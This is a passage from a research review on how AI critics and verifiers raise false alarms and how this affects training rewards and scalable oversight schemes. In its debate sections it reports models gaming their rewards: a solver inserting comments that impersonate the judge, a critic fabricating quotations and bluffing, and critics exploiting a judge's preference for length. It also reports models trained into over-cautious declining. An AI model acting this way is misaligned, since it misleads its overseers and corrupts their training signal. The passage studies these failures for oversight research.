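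Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the problem, because the models refused about as many questions as models trained with equally strict random rejections. A majority vote of five judges did not prevent it, since the judges tended to doubt the same answers.

These results are compatible with Egashira and colleagues' finding. Their models could earn the full reward by giving the same answer in another language, with no loss of accuracy. In Yue and Vance's experiment, answers on one subject were rejected, and the model was rewarded for declining instead.

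Systematic false alarms may also be common on hard problems. One study in *Checking the Checkers* found that a model without a reference answer rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest quarter. If such a verifier supplied the reward, correct responses would be most likely to go unrewarded on the hardest problems, where the model being trained has the most to learn.

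### Can a training check be too sensitive?

Trębacz and colleagues consider over-sensitivity acceptable in OpenAI's training checks, though not in its deployed reviewer. They note that training checks can have extra information about the task, which removes the need to guess what a developer intended. That information should prevent some false alarms.

The main argument for strict checks is that training reinforces whatever a verifier accepts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* considers wrong acceptances more dangerous than wrong rejections, because a model can learn to earn rewards without solving the task. *OS-Themis* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, likewise argues for accepting slightly fewer successful attempts if this removes wrong acceptances. Egashira and colleagues' "python" experiment shows that wrong acceptances can seriously harm training.

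Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that a small verifier in their coding experiments rejected slightly fewer correct programs than a larger one but accepted more wrong ones, and the model trained with it did worse. They ran each verifier only once, and caution that their results do not establish that wrong acceptances are inherently more harmful than wrong rejections.

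Strict checks are also less useful if their rejections are unreliable. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats a verifier's rejections as trustworthy and its acceptances as unproven. This approach suits a language model that checked its own answers to olympiad problems. The model caught only 9% to 13% of the wrong answers, but nearly all of its rejections were justified. The approach would work poorly with Xu and colleagues' checker, because more than a third of its rejections were mistaken.

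Trębacz and colleagues warn that optimising a model too strongly to satisfy a training check may make it "overly cautious or stylised". Yue and Vance's experiment supports the warning about caution, at least for factual questions with a reward for declining to answer. It also gives some support to the warning about style. When a judge favoured long answers, the models gave longer answers to new questions in all eight training runs.

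*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) finds that many popular reward models that give graded scores are "highly oversensitive", even though they are good at telling better responses from worse ones. Small differences in score can reward features that don't matter, much as a nitpicking reviewer would. In the paper's experiments, all of which used Llama 3.1 8B, grouping similar scores produced better models.

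None of these experiments tests OpenAI's warning on code. If a checker often objects to missing error handling, a coding model might learn to add it everywhere, even where it is useless. A fair test would train one copy of a model with that checker and another with equally frequent random rejections, as Yue and Vance did for factual questions, then compare the code the two copies write. Developers could also count rejected correct answers separately for each kind of task during training, since an overall false-alarm rate can hide a kind of task on which the verifier rejects almost every correct answer.

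## Can false criticisms be filtered out without losing real ones?

Teams that use a critic often can't retrain it, but they can filter its output. They can combine several reviews, recheck each criticism, require evidence, or discard criticisms that the critic is unsure about. Any of these methods can remove real criticisms along with false ones, and few studies measure how many real ones are lost.

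### Combining several reviews

Suppose eight reviewers work independently. Each flags 10% of correct items and has a 50% chance of catching a given flaw. The outcome depends on how many flags it takes to reject an item:

| Flags needed to reject | Correct items rejected | Flaws caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 57% | 99.6% |
| 2 of 8 | 19% | 96.5% |
| 3 of 8 | 3.8% | 85.5% |
| 5 of 8 (majority) | 0.04% | 36% |

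If one flag is enough to reject a piece of work, the group catches almost every flaw but rejects more than half of the correct work. A majority rule almost eliminates false alarms, but it catches fewer flaws than a single reviewer. In this example, requiring three flags catches more flaws than a single reviewer and raises fewer false alarms.

Real reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens all of these effects. In the extreme case, all eight flag the same 10% of correct items and catch the same half of the flaws, so every voting rule gives the same result as one reviewer.

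Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, and the majority answer of 100 people served as the key. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With φ at 0.39, the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6. Their majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel of independent judges. Some of the errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that ten judges were worth 3.5, and that differences in model family or prompt style did not eliminate the shared errors.

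Asking the same model again also reverses few of its rejections. Farrag sampled a second verdict for each of 167 rejections of programs labelled correct, and only 28 of the new verdicts were acceptances.

A different model may help more. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) reused 30 pieces of work with planted errors from an earlier study of reviewing in a fresh session, also by Song. Two separate reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the work, together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model together found 56.7%. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Simply pooling reviews that overlap less is also likely to add more false reports.

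Jain and colleagues had the most success when they rejected a piece of student feedback if at least four of 14 judges called it invalid. This rule caught 30.9% of the invalid items and kept 95.5% of the valid ones, while a majority rule caught only 19.2% of the invalid items. If each judge had independently caught 25% of invalid items and rejected 4% of valid ones, the four-vote rule would have caught 48% of invalid items and rejected only 0.2% of valid ones. Most of the judges caught fewer than 25%, which explains part of the shortfall, and errors the judges shared probably explain much of the rest. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find the best threshold.

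### Pessimistic verification

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, deliberately chose the strictest rule, under which a proof fails if any check finds an error. They tested three versions:

- **Simple:** the model checks the whole proof several times in parallel.
- **Vertical:** the model splits the proof into short blocks of lines and examines each one closely.
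- **Progressive:** the model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error.

The progressive version worked best for the compute it used. On 1,000 graded solutions to olympiad-level problems, GPT-5-mini made up to seven checks per proof. Its miss rate fell from about 34% with a single check to 18%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 8% to 15%. Seven independent checks with an 8% false-alarm rate would have rejected about 45% of correct proofs, so the checks evidently tended to raise false alarms on the same proofs. The verifier's ability to distinguish flawed proofs from correct ones (d') rose only from about 1.8 to 1.9, while its reluctance to flag errors (c) fell from about 0.5 to 0.1. By the benchmark's labels, the method mostly made the verifier stricter. Majority voting had almost no effect.

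Huang and colleagues accept the extra false alarms for two reasons. They argue that finding errors is the hard part of checking a proof, so a single check will often miss one, and repetition makes up for this. They also argue that a model usually has sound reasons when it does point to a specific error. To test this, they read a sample of the complaints that the models had made about proofs labelled correct:

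| Model | Critical error that the graders had missed | Minor error | Baseless complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

For the three stronger models, most apparent false alarms were real errors, though some were minor. The samples are small, and Huang and colleagues did the sorting themselves, but the contrast with Qwen is large. Rejecting on any flag makes sense for a model whose flags are nearly always justified, but not for one that is wrong 18 times out of 20.

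The consequences of a false alarm also matter. Huang and colleagues used the method to guide Gemini 3 Pro through the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where rejecting a proof only led to another revision. The score rose from 13 points out of 42 without checking to 17 with twelve simple checks and 22 with progressive ones, which also used about a quarter fewer tokens than the simple checks. But the score on the fifth problem fell from 6 to 4 with both methods, and in a separate test the model spoiled some correct solutions while revising them.

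### Checking each criticism again

Voting on whole items leaves out the specific problems reviewers report. A second model can instead check whether each reported problem exists, as the trained meta-verifiers did for proofs.

Suppose a critic flags 95% of flawed items and 40% of correct ones, and a checker then upholds 90% of the true criticisms and 15% of the false ones. Together they flag 85.5% of flawed items (0.95 × 0.90) and 6% of correct ones (0.40 × 0.15). If one item in ten is flawed, adding the checker raises precision from 21% to 61%.

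This calculation is optimistic if the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the critic, because it may then uphold more of the false criticisms. If the checker upheld 60% of them, the pair would flag 24% of correct items. False criticisms are also harder to filter out of long reviews. If the critic makes three false criticisms of each correct item it flags, and the checker has a 15% chance of upholding each one, about 15% of all correct items will still have at least one false criticism after checking.

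Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, measured what such a check loses. They tested a reviewer for the video company Kuaishou on code changes that had caused costly faults. Three copies of a model review each change and score their own comments from 1 to 7 on whether the problem is more than a nitpick, whether it is real, and how serious it is. The system drops comments that score 4 or less on either of the first two, keeps each reviewer's five most serious, and merges those that more than one reviewer made. A validator then looks at the code again and rescores what is left. Its effect depended heavily on the model, and all of the models are now old:

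| Model | Known bugs caught, without and with validator | False or irrelevant comments, without and with validator |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.1% → 20.0% | 87.8% → 75.4% |
| Mistral Large | 26.7% → 26.7% | 91.1% → 87.1% |
| Qwen2 72B | 40.0% → 26.7% | 91.2% → 90.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20.0% → 2.2% | 84.4% → 37.0% |

With the largest Llama model, the validator discarded more than a third of the real bugs that the earlier stages had found. With Qwen2, it discarded a third and removed hardly any noise. With Mistral, it discarded none of the real bugs. The 70B model's low figure for false comments is misleading, because its validator rejected almost everything and changes with no comments apparently count as having no false ones.

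Lu and colleagues attribute the bugs lost by the validator to misleading context from earlier stages, comments attached to slightly wrong lines, limits on input length, and random variation in the scores. A single Llama 405B reviewer also lost bugs when it kept only its five most serious comments. The share of bugs caught fell from 33.3% to 25.9%, while the share of false comments fell by only two percentage points, so the model's ranking by seriousness was evidently a poor guide to which comments were real.

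A newer system lost fewer real findings. *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (2026) describes an agent that looks for security flaws, and compares runs with and without a stage that checks its findings. Median precision was 47% with the stage and 35% without it. Recall was 25% with the stage and 20% without it. The difference in recall could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the check discarded many real flaws. Models rather than people judged which findings were real.

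A checker can also be told to try to disprove a criticism. In *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026), agents tried to disprove about 171 suspected security flaws, mostly without seeing the reasoning behind them, and eliminated about 79%. Agarwal did not measure how many of the eliminated flaws were real. Agreement among the agents was unreliable both for confirming flaws and for rejecting them. Ten agents unanimously confirmed a suspected flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that would have let attackers decrypt messages by watching how the software responded to altered ones. Another agent then compiled the library and ran three tests, which showed that the responses an attacker would need to tell apart were identical.

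### Requiring evidence

The OpenSSL case is an argument for making critics prove their claims. How much proof helps depends on what kind it is.

A quotation from the work is the easiest kind of evidence to check, because a text search can confirm that the quoted words exist. Requiring one exposes only criticisms of things that aren't in the work. Of the 453 pieces of feedback that Jain and colleagues' experts judged invalid, 91 referred to code missing from the student's program, so requiring a quotation would have directly exposed about a fifth of them. The rest were wrong about code that did exist.

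A working demonstration is much stronger evidence that a reported flaw is real. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) gives the example of an agent that claims to have found an SQL injection flaw. The agent has to supply two web requests, one that makes the database pause for one second and one that makes it pause for five. A separate program sends both requests and measures the difference. The agent can adapt the requests to the target, but it can't get the claim accepted without producing the delay.

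Even a demonstration can mislead. In one of Agarwal's cases, a program meant to detect a leak in a library detected its own calculation instead. Agarwal then added a rule that a demonstration must measure the target's behaviour. The fix-guided filter has a related weakness because it depends on tests that exercise the disputed behaviour.

A test can also fail because the developer changed the code's behaviour on purpose, in which case the failure is accurate but nothing is wrong. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes a system that writes tests to catch faults in risky code changes. Automatic assessors cut the number of results that people had to review by 70%, but an engineer still has to say whether the change was intended.

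For criticisms of statistical models, the evidence can be a significance test. Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024), in *CriticAL*, built an early system of this kind:

1. A language model writes a short program that computes some summary of the data, such as the difference in radon levels between basements and first floors.
2. The system generates many artificial datasets from the statistical model and computes the same summary for each.
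3. The criticism stands only if the real data give a more extreme value than nearly all of the artificial ones.

Testing more criticisms makes it more likely that a false one will pass by chance. If a statistical model is sound and 20 independent criticisms each have a 1% chance of passing, there is an 18% chance that at least one passes. CriticAL therefore applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. In experiments with artificial data, its false-alarm rate closely followed the threshold Li and colleagues set.

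In one example, the statistical model of radon levels wrongly left out the floor of the house. CriticAL reduced 20 criticisms to five, of which four identified the missing variable and the other described a real symptom. A language model without CriticAL's tests also recommended adding irrelevant variables. The method works only if the statistical model can generate data. It also doesn't filter out nitpicks, because with enough data even a trivial discrepancy becomes statistically significant.

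### Criticisms that no test can settle

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turns human reviewers' comments into executable tests, so this approach isn't limited to crashes and security flaws. But many valid criticisms can't be tested this way. A program can pass every test and still be hard to extend. An essay can have a weak argument without containing a false statement. A proof can have a gap even when the theorem is true and therefore has no counterexample.

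Some criticisms depend on information outside the work. Agarwal also reviewed the text of the C++ standard, where there was nothing to run, and relied on the standards committee to accept or reject the reports. Several agents agreed on one reported defect that was actually a deliberate decision, recorded only in a proposal's change history. *uReview* (Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, 2025) says that Uber's code reviewer can't properly assess system design because it sees the code but not the database schemas, earlier changes or technical documents.

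Testable criticisms can also be rejected for lack of a good demonstration. Agarwal's agents unanimously dismissed an overflow in the colour-management library lcms2 because triggering it seemed to take a 174-megabyte file, which an attacker would have trouble delivering. Another agent, told to look for ways to exploit the flaw, found a 4.8-kilobyte file that worked, and the flaw received an official vulnerability number. A team that discards every criticism lacking a demonstration will miss flaws like this one and lose most criticism of design. It could instead let demonstrated faults block a change and show the other criticisms as optional comments.

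### Confidence thresholds and abstention

When there is no evidence to check, a team can fall back on the critic's confidence and post only comments above some threshold. To set that threshold by weighing the harm of false criticisms against the harm of missing real ones, the team needs calibrated confidence, meaning that, for example, about 80% of comments with a stated confidence of 80% are right. If a model is overconfident in a consistent way, the team can correct for it by labelling a sample of comments as right or wrong and replacing each confidence level with the share of comments at that level that were right.

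Calibration is not enough to filter out false criticisms, because the scores also have to differ between true and false ones. In the restaurant experiment, for example, Qwen3-Next's scores were nearly the same for false alarms and correct acceptances. Recalibrating them would bring them closer to the model's actual accuracy, but no threshold could separate the two groups.

Uber uses a second prompt to score each comment, and sets separate thresholds for each type of reviewer, programming language and category of comment. This makes sense if the same score means different things for a null-pointer bug and a naming suggestion, but it takes a lot of data. Three types of reviewer, six languages and ten categories would need 180 thresholds, and setting each one from 100 examples would require 18,000 labelled comments. Even 100 labels give only a rough estimate, because if 21 of the 100 comments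 are right, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 30%.

Uber reports that developers rate 75% of the comments as useful and address 65%. It counts a comment as addressed if five new reviews of the final code don't repeat it. An invented complaint that the model happens not to repeat would therefore count as addressed, so the measure is a doubtful basis for setting thresholds.

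A verifier can also abstain and pass uncertain items to a person. Kohli's results show the limits of using disagreement between models to identify those items. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, so people would have to review the other 68%, and 29 of the unanimous verdicts would still be wrong. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. *Trust-or-Escalate*, which Kohli discusses, instead uses a single model's confidence to decide when to involve a person, and guarantees a level of reliability.

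With any of these filters, the team normally gets feedback only on the comments it posts. If a filter discards a comment about a real bug, no developer sees it, and the team doesn't learn of the mistake. The team can estimate how many real criticisms it loses by having experts check a random sample of the discarded comments. If the filter discards 1,000 comments and the experts find five real criticisms in a sample of 100, the best estimate is that it discarded 50 real criticisms, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 110.

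## What do overcritical models do to scalable oversight?

In a typical scalable oversight scheme, a strong model does some work, a critic points out flaws in it, and a weaker judge uses the criticism to decide whether to accept the work. The judge may be a person or a smaller model, and its verdicts often become the training signal for the strong model. False criticism undermines the scheme if the judge can't recognize it.

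### The assumption that checking is easier than finding

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested whether model-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries. They assumed that judging a critique is easier than judging the work itself, just as confirming a reported bug is easier than finding it. Paid labelers read a passage and a summary of one aspect of it, then listed the summary's flaws. Some also saw up to eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. These labelers found about 50% more flaws than those who saw none, and took only slightly longer.

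When asked for a critique, the model always produced one, even if the summary was perfect. Labelers found fault with 78% of the model-written summaries with the model's help, compared with 54% without it, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Saunders and colleagues recognized that they could not tell from these figures whether labelers had noticed real flaws or accepted false ones.

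In one experiment, people wrote summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw, and labelers criticized them with or without the help of model-written critiques. Labelers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it. The summary writers judged 73% of the labelers' criticisms valid without help and 71% with it, so precision hardly changed. But labelers with help made more criticisms, both valid and invalid. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Every summary had a flaw, so the experiment doesn't show how often the critiques would lead labelers to fault a sound one.

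### CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues moved the scheme to code and trained their critic, CriticGPT, on human ratings:

1. A contractor inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written, and described the bug as if reporting it in a review. The contractor was also supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. The same contractor compared four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from the contractor's own description. The ratings, from 1 to 7, covered whether a critique caught the bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it contained invented problems or nitpicks, and how helpful it was overall.
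3. A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings.
4. Reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

The inserted bugs gave contractors something definite to look for. When McAleese and colleagues used only unaltered code, contractors agreed less about which critiques were better, and the resulting critics did much worse. But most of the training code contained a bug, so the critic saw few cases in which it should have found nothing.

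McAleese and colleagues then added a search. Each comment in a critique refers to a highlighted passage of the code. The search repeatedly forces the model to highlight another passage, samples several continuations, and keeps the ones with the best reward scores. From 28 candidate critiques, it picks the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + bonus × number of highlighted passages

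Suppose the reward model gives 2.0 to a critique with two highlights and 1.4 to one with four, and each highlight adds a fixed bonus. The first critique ranks higher if the bonus is below 0.3, and the second ranks higher if it is above 0.3. True and false comments get the same bonus, so only the reward model's score can count against an invented bug. Across four settings of the bonus, the average number of highlights per critique ranged from two to five.

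CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each task. But critiques that made more claims invented more bugs as well as catching more. Similarly, models that invented bugs more often were also more likely to catch real ones. CriticGPT invented fewer problems than ChatGPT but still many more than people did.

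When contractors edited CriticGPT's comments, the resulting critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented problems and nitpicks. No setting of the search did as well in both respects. The contractors could therefore recognize some of the false criticism, but not all of it. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing invented problems.

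In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a contractor rechecked the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second contractors checked "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings to 6%.

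This is good evidence that the critic found problems people had missed, but it also means about three quarters of its reports on these answers revealed no substantial problem. If 6% is the base rate, a report raised the odds of a substantial problem about fivefold. The true increase may be smaller, because contractors without a critique probably overlooked some problems and contractors with one may have accepted some false claims.

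McAleese and colleagues did not test whether critiques lead to better-trained models, although that was their purpose. They considered the test too expensive because it would have meant collecting ratings and training a model separately with and without critiques, and again for each balance between caught and invented bugs. They assumed that catching more bugs would help, but warned that a critic could introduce consistent biases into the ratings. They also left open whether another model could help people check the critiques.

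### What a flag is worth

For a judge who can't check a criticism, the chance that flagged work is flawed is simply the critic's precision. If one item in ten is flawed and the critic flags 95% of the flawed ones, that chance is 68% when the critic also flags 5% of correct items, but only 15% when it flags 60% of them. In terms of odds,

odds of a flaw after a flag = odds before × (hit rate / false-alarm rate)

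The ratio is 19 for the first critic and about 1.6 for the second. For a critic that always objects it is 1, so a flag leaves the chance of a flaw unchanged at 10%. The second critic is more informative when it doesn't flag an item, because the item then has only a 1.4% chance of being flawed, but it leaves only a little more than a third of items unflagged.

A judge who can check the reason given for an objection has another source of evidence. The table compares two hypothetical judges who both uphold 90% of real objections. The good judge also upholds 10% of false objections, while the poor one upholds 60%.

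| Critic | Chance of a flaw after a flag | After the good judge upholds it | After the poor judge upholds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 5% of correct items | 68% | 95% | 76% |
| Flags 60% of correct items | 15% | 61% | 21% |
| Always objects | 10% | 50% | 14% |

Even a critic that always objects can help a good judge by showing where to look, but the judge's own check then provides all the evidence. A poor judge gets almost nothing from such a critic. The calculation somewhat overstates how much critics help, because it assumes that the critic names the real flaw whenever there is one, and that a strong critic's false objections are as easy to recognize as a weak critic's.

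### Judges who check and judges who defer

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured separately how critics affect judges' verdicts on correct and wrong answers. It tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker one. The stronger model answered each question and, as a critic, agreed or disagreed with the answer, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The questions were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 visual puzzles from the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2. The rates below are calculated from the paper's counts and compare judges who saw only the answer with judges who also saw the critic's opening statement.

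| Critic and judge | Correct answers the critic rejected | Correct answers the judge rejected, without and with critic | Wrong answers the judge accepted, without and with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash (puzzles) | 1% | 17% → 0% | 36% → 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 (puzzles) | 3% | 35% → 1% | 40% → 49% |
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B (code) | 5% | 6% → 5% | 65% → 30% |
| gpt-oss 120B and 20B (code) | 4% | 5% → 5% | 40% → 46% |
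| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B (code) | 16% | 21% → 17% | 32% → 32% |

The Gemini figures are rougher than the others because the answers were not always the same across its runs.

The critic did not make the judge reject more correct answers in any of the five pairings. When judging alone, Claude Opus 4.5 rejected a third of the correct puzzle solutions. The critic's agreement corrected nearly all of these mistakes, but it also led the judge to accept slightly more wrong solutions. This was possible because the critics were free to agree. In the programming debates, the prompt warned the critic that it would lose if it objected to a solution that the judge found correct. Because these critics were restrained, the results are only weak evidence of how a harsh critic would affect a judge.

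Elasky and colleagues also had Claude Opus read samples of the verdicts to see how the judges reached them. In the three pairings where debate improved the judge's overall performance, the judges did their own checking in 78% to 100% of their correct verdicts. The gpt-oss judge checked 67% to 82% of the time without a critic. With one, it checked only 16% to 31% of the time and tended to summarize the critic's statement as if it were testimony.

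In one case, the critic correctly warned this judge that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the program handled zero as a special case, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. A judge that doesn't check the program could also accept a false objection.

Most of the false objections that Elasky and colleagues examined in the programming debates came from tracing the code incorrectly. In a problem called "The Tournament", the critic skipped a line that lowered a counter when tracing a correct program, and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. False objections were much rarer in the puzzles. They suggest this is because an invented rule is easy to test against a puzzle's worked examples, whereas an invented trace looks plausible to anyone who doesn't run the code.

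A judge can also invent an objection. In another programming debate, the solution was correct and the critic agreed with it, but the judge rejected it, claiming that an index of −1 would overwrite the last item in a list. The line just above ruled out that case. The judge's instructions told it to be suspicious of the solution's author and to verify the code independently. Elasky and colleagues tried removing the sceptical instructions. Without a critic, the 35B Qwen judge's score, which gives equal weight to correct and wrong answers, rose from 0.66 to 0.75. The gpt-oss judge's score fell from 0.79 to 0.72, partly because it made more formatting errors.

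### Can a rebuttal cancel a false objection?

Debate lets whoever wrote an answer reply to an objection, which should help if the objection is false. In four of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, however, adding the replies left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged.

Replies had more effect on the weakest judge, Qwen3 4B. They turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections. The judge's false-alarm rate fell from 17% to 12%, but its miss rate rose from 32% to 43%. The replies made this judge more willing to accept answers in general, and they cancelled true objections as well as false ones. Its ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones (d') stayed at about 1.4, while its bias toward accepting (c) rose from 0.2 to 0.5.

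Refuting an objection can also take more work than making one. In "The Tournament", the author replied by pointing to the line the critic had left out, and the critic repeated its faulty trace. To settle the matter, the judge would have had to follow the program through several rounds of a loop. But Saunders and colleagues' labelers needed little extra time to deal with eight critiques of a summary, probably because they could compare most claims directly with the passage. The work of refuting a false objection thus depends on how easily the judge can check the facts.

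### When training rewards the critic for winning

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, came close to the experiment that McAleese and colleagues could not afford. They trained a model with criticism-assisted rewards, but used a language model as the judge instead of a person. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class both solved mathematics problems and criticised the solutions. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the share against. They used the answer key only to measure progress.

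Under this rule, a critic gains nothing by saying that a solution is correct. Early in training the critic often did so anyway, but by the end it rarely did. One version of the prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and raise only significant flaws, but training completely overrode that instruction. The critic learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped and to nitpick the wording of problems, such as by asking whether the numbers were real or complex. The nitpicks rarely won a majority of the votes.

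Even so, training with this critic worked better than training without one. The solver's best accuracy on new problems was about 75%, compared with 73% without a critic and 77% with rewards based on the answer key. The larger benefit came later in training. The solver's accuracy held steady with a critic, but without one the solver learned to fool the judge, for instance by inserting comments that impersonated it, and accuracy declined. The judge worked through the solution and the objections step by step, so it could benefit from a critic that almost always objected, like the good judge in the calculation above.

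This success depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, its critiques grew long and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will usually learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. But a word limit may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

Another test used a judge that could not reason before answering and had to keep its response under 50 words. Against this judge, the critic mostly bluffed, and the judge was easily swayed. The critic made up quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and wrote in bold and capitals. Letting the solver reply helped in this case, raising the judge's accuracy on new problems nearly to that of the normal judge without a reply. In its replies, the solver also used capitals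 and made accusations against the critic.

Replies did not help the normal judge, which agrees with Elasky and colleagues' results. The two studies differ on weak judges, perhaps because Kenton and colleagues trained the models on these exchanges while Elasky and colleagues only tested them.

A truthful critic may be harder to train. Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong, and the critic improved slowly. The same model readily learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones when it gave the verdict itself, so the difficulty lay in persuading the judge.

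Another training experiment, by Wells and colleagues (2026), went less well. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques. They note that Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which the model could already solve. Kenton and colleagues summarize the judge's performance in their own experiment with a single correlation, so it is unclear how many correct solutions lost votes to false objections.

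### Do errors compound in critiques of critiques?

If a judge can't assess a critique, another critic could assess it first, and so on. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with people and models. At the first level, a critic reads two answers to a multiple-choice question, comments on them, and gives its own answer. At the second level, another critic reads the question, the two answers and two of these critiques, then gives its own answer.

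When people wrote the critiques, errors did not build up from one level to the next. On 64 school mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 66% for the initial answers to 83% for critiques, 91% for critiques of critiques, and 94% for a third level, the last a gain of only two questions. The extra levels take more labour, but a majority vote among seven initial answers, which takes about as much work as the whole chain, reached only 86%.

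People gained less from extra levels of critique when a model had written everything before the final step. On harder mathematics questions, they answered 44% correctly on their own and 69% after reading two answers from Qwen2.5 72B. They answered 70% correctly when they also read the model's critiques of those answers, and 66% when its critiques of the critiques were added.

Models did worse in the critic's role. On questions that the models usually got wrong, Wen and colleagues sorted the results by whether the two inputs to each level were right:

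| Share answered correctly | Both inputs right | One right, one wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, first level | 64.3% | 42.3% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, second level | 89.8% | 46.5% | 4.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, third level | 92.8% | 51.1% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, first level | 98.4% | 55.5% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, second level | 97.1% | 55.7% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, third level | 98.9% | 52.3% | 1.3% |

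When both answers were right, Gemma's first-level critic still gave a wrong answer more than a third of the time. Qwen almost never did this, but it also almost never gave a right answer when both were wrong.

To see what this does to a chain, let p be the chance that each input is right, and let a, m and w be the three rates in a row of the table. If the inputs are independent, the next level is right with probability

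p²a + 2p(1 − p)m + (1 − p)²w

With p at 50%, choosing one of the two inputs at random would leave accuracy at 50%. Gemma's first level lowers it to about 41%, while Qwen's raises it to about 53%. Qwen's critiques therefore reduce errors only slightly. The gain would be even smaller if its inputs were less independent than the formula assumes, which is likely because they came from the same model. Both models are now old, and a stronger critic might do much better on mixed inputs.

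Longer reviews by people have the same drawback as pessimistic verification. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses reviews in which a person questions a model about a claim, accepts the claim after enough successful checks, and rejects it as soon as one fails. Each further check gives a true claim another chance to fail, because the person can make mistakes and the model can defend the claim badly. The paper shows that breaking a review into small checks can still be better than doing one large check, if each small check is easy enough for the person to do reliably.

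### Are misses the greater danger?

There is a serious case for accepting false alarms. Elasky and colleagues, like some researchers who study training verifiers, consider it worse to reward a wrong answer than to withhold a reward from a right one. In their experiments, most judges also erred toward acceptance. Wrongly accepted answers made up at least 70% of the errors in 14 of 20 combinations of models and debate format. A critic that makes such judges more suspicious pushes them in the right direction. Chen and colleagues estimated that their restaurant auditors would break even if a miss were fifteen times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio might be far higher when a miss could mean deploying a dangerous system.

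The strength of this argument depends on whether a critic that raises more false alarms also catches more flaws. In the earlier calculation, the critics that flagged 5% and 60% of correct items both caught 95% of flaws, so the harsher critic's extra false alarms brought no benefit. With CriticGPT, a larger bonus for highlighted passages led to more invented bugs but also more real bugs caught, so someone very worried about missing bugs could reasonably choose the larger bonus.

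Very high stakes can also make a harsh critic irrelevant. Of every 1,000 items, the critic that flags 60% of correct items flags 95 flawed and 540 correct ones, and passes 5 flawed and 360 correct ones. A judge who can't check its reasons should reject the flagged items if a miss is at least 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm (540/95). But if a miss is more than 72 times as bad (360/5), the judge should reject the unflagged items too, and no longer needs the critic. For the critic that flags only 5% of correct items, the flags affect the decision over a much wider range, from about 0.5 to 171 times as bad.

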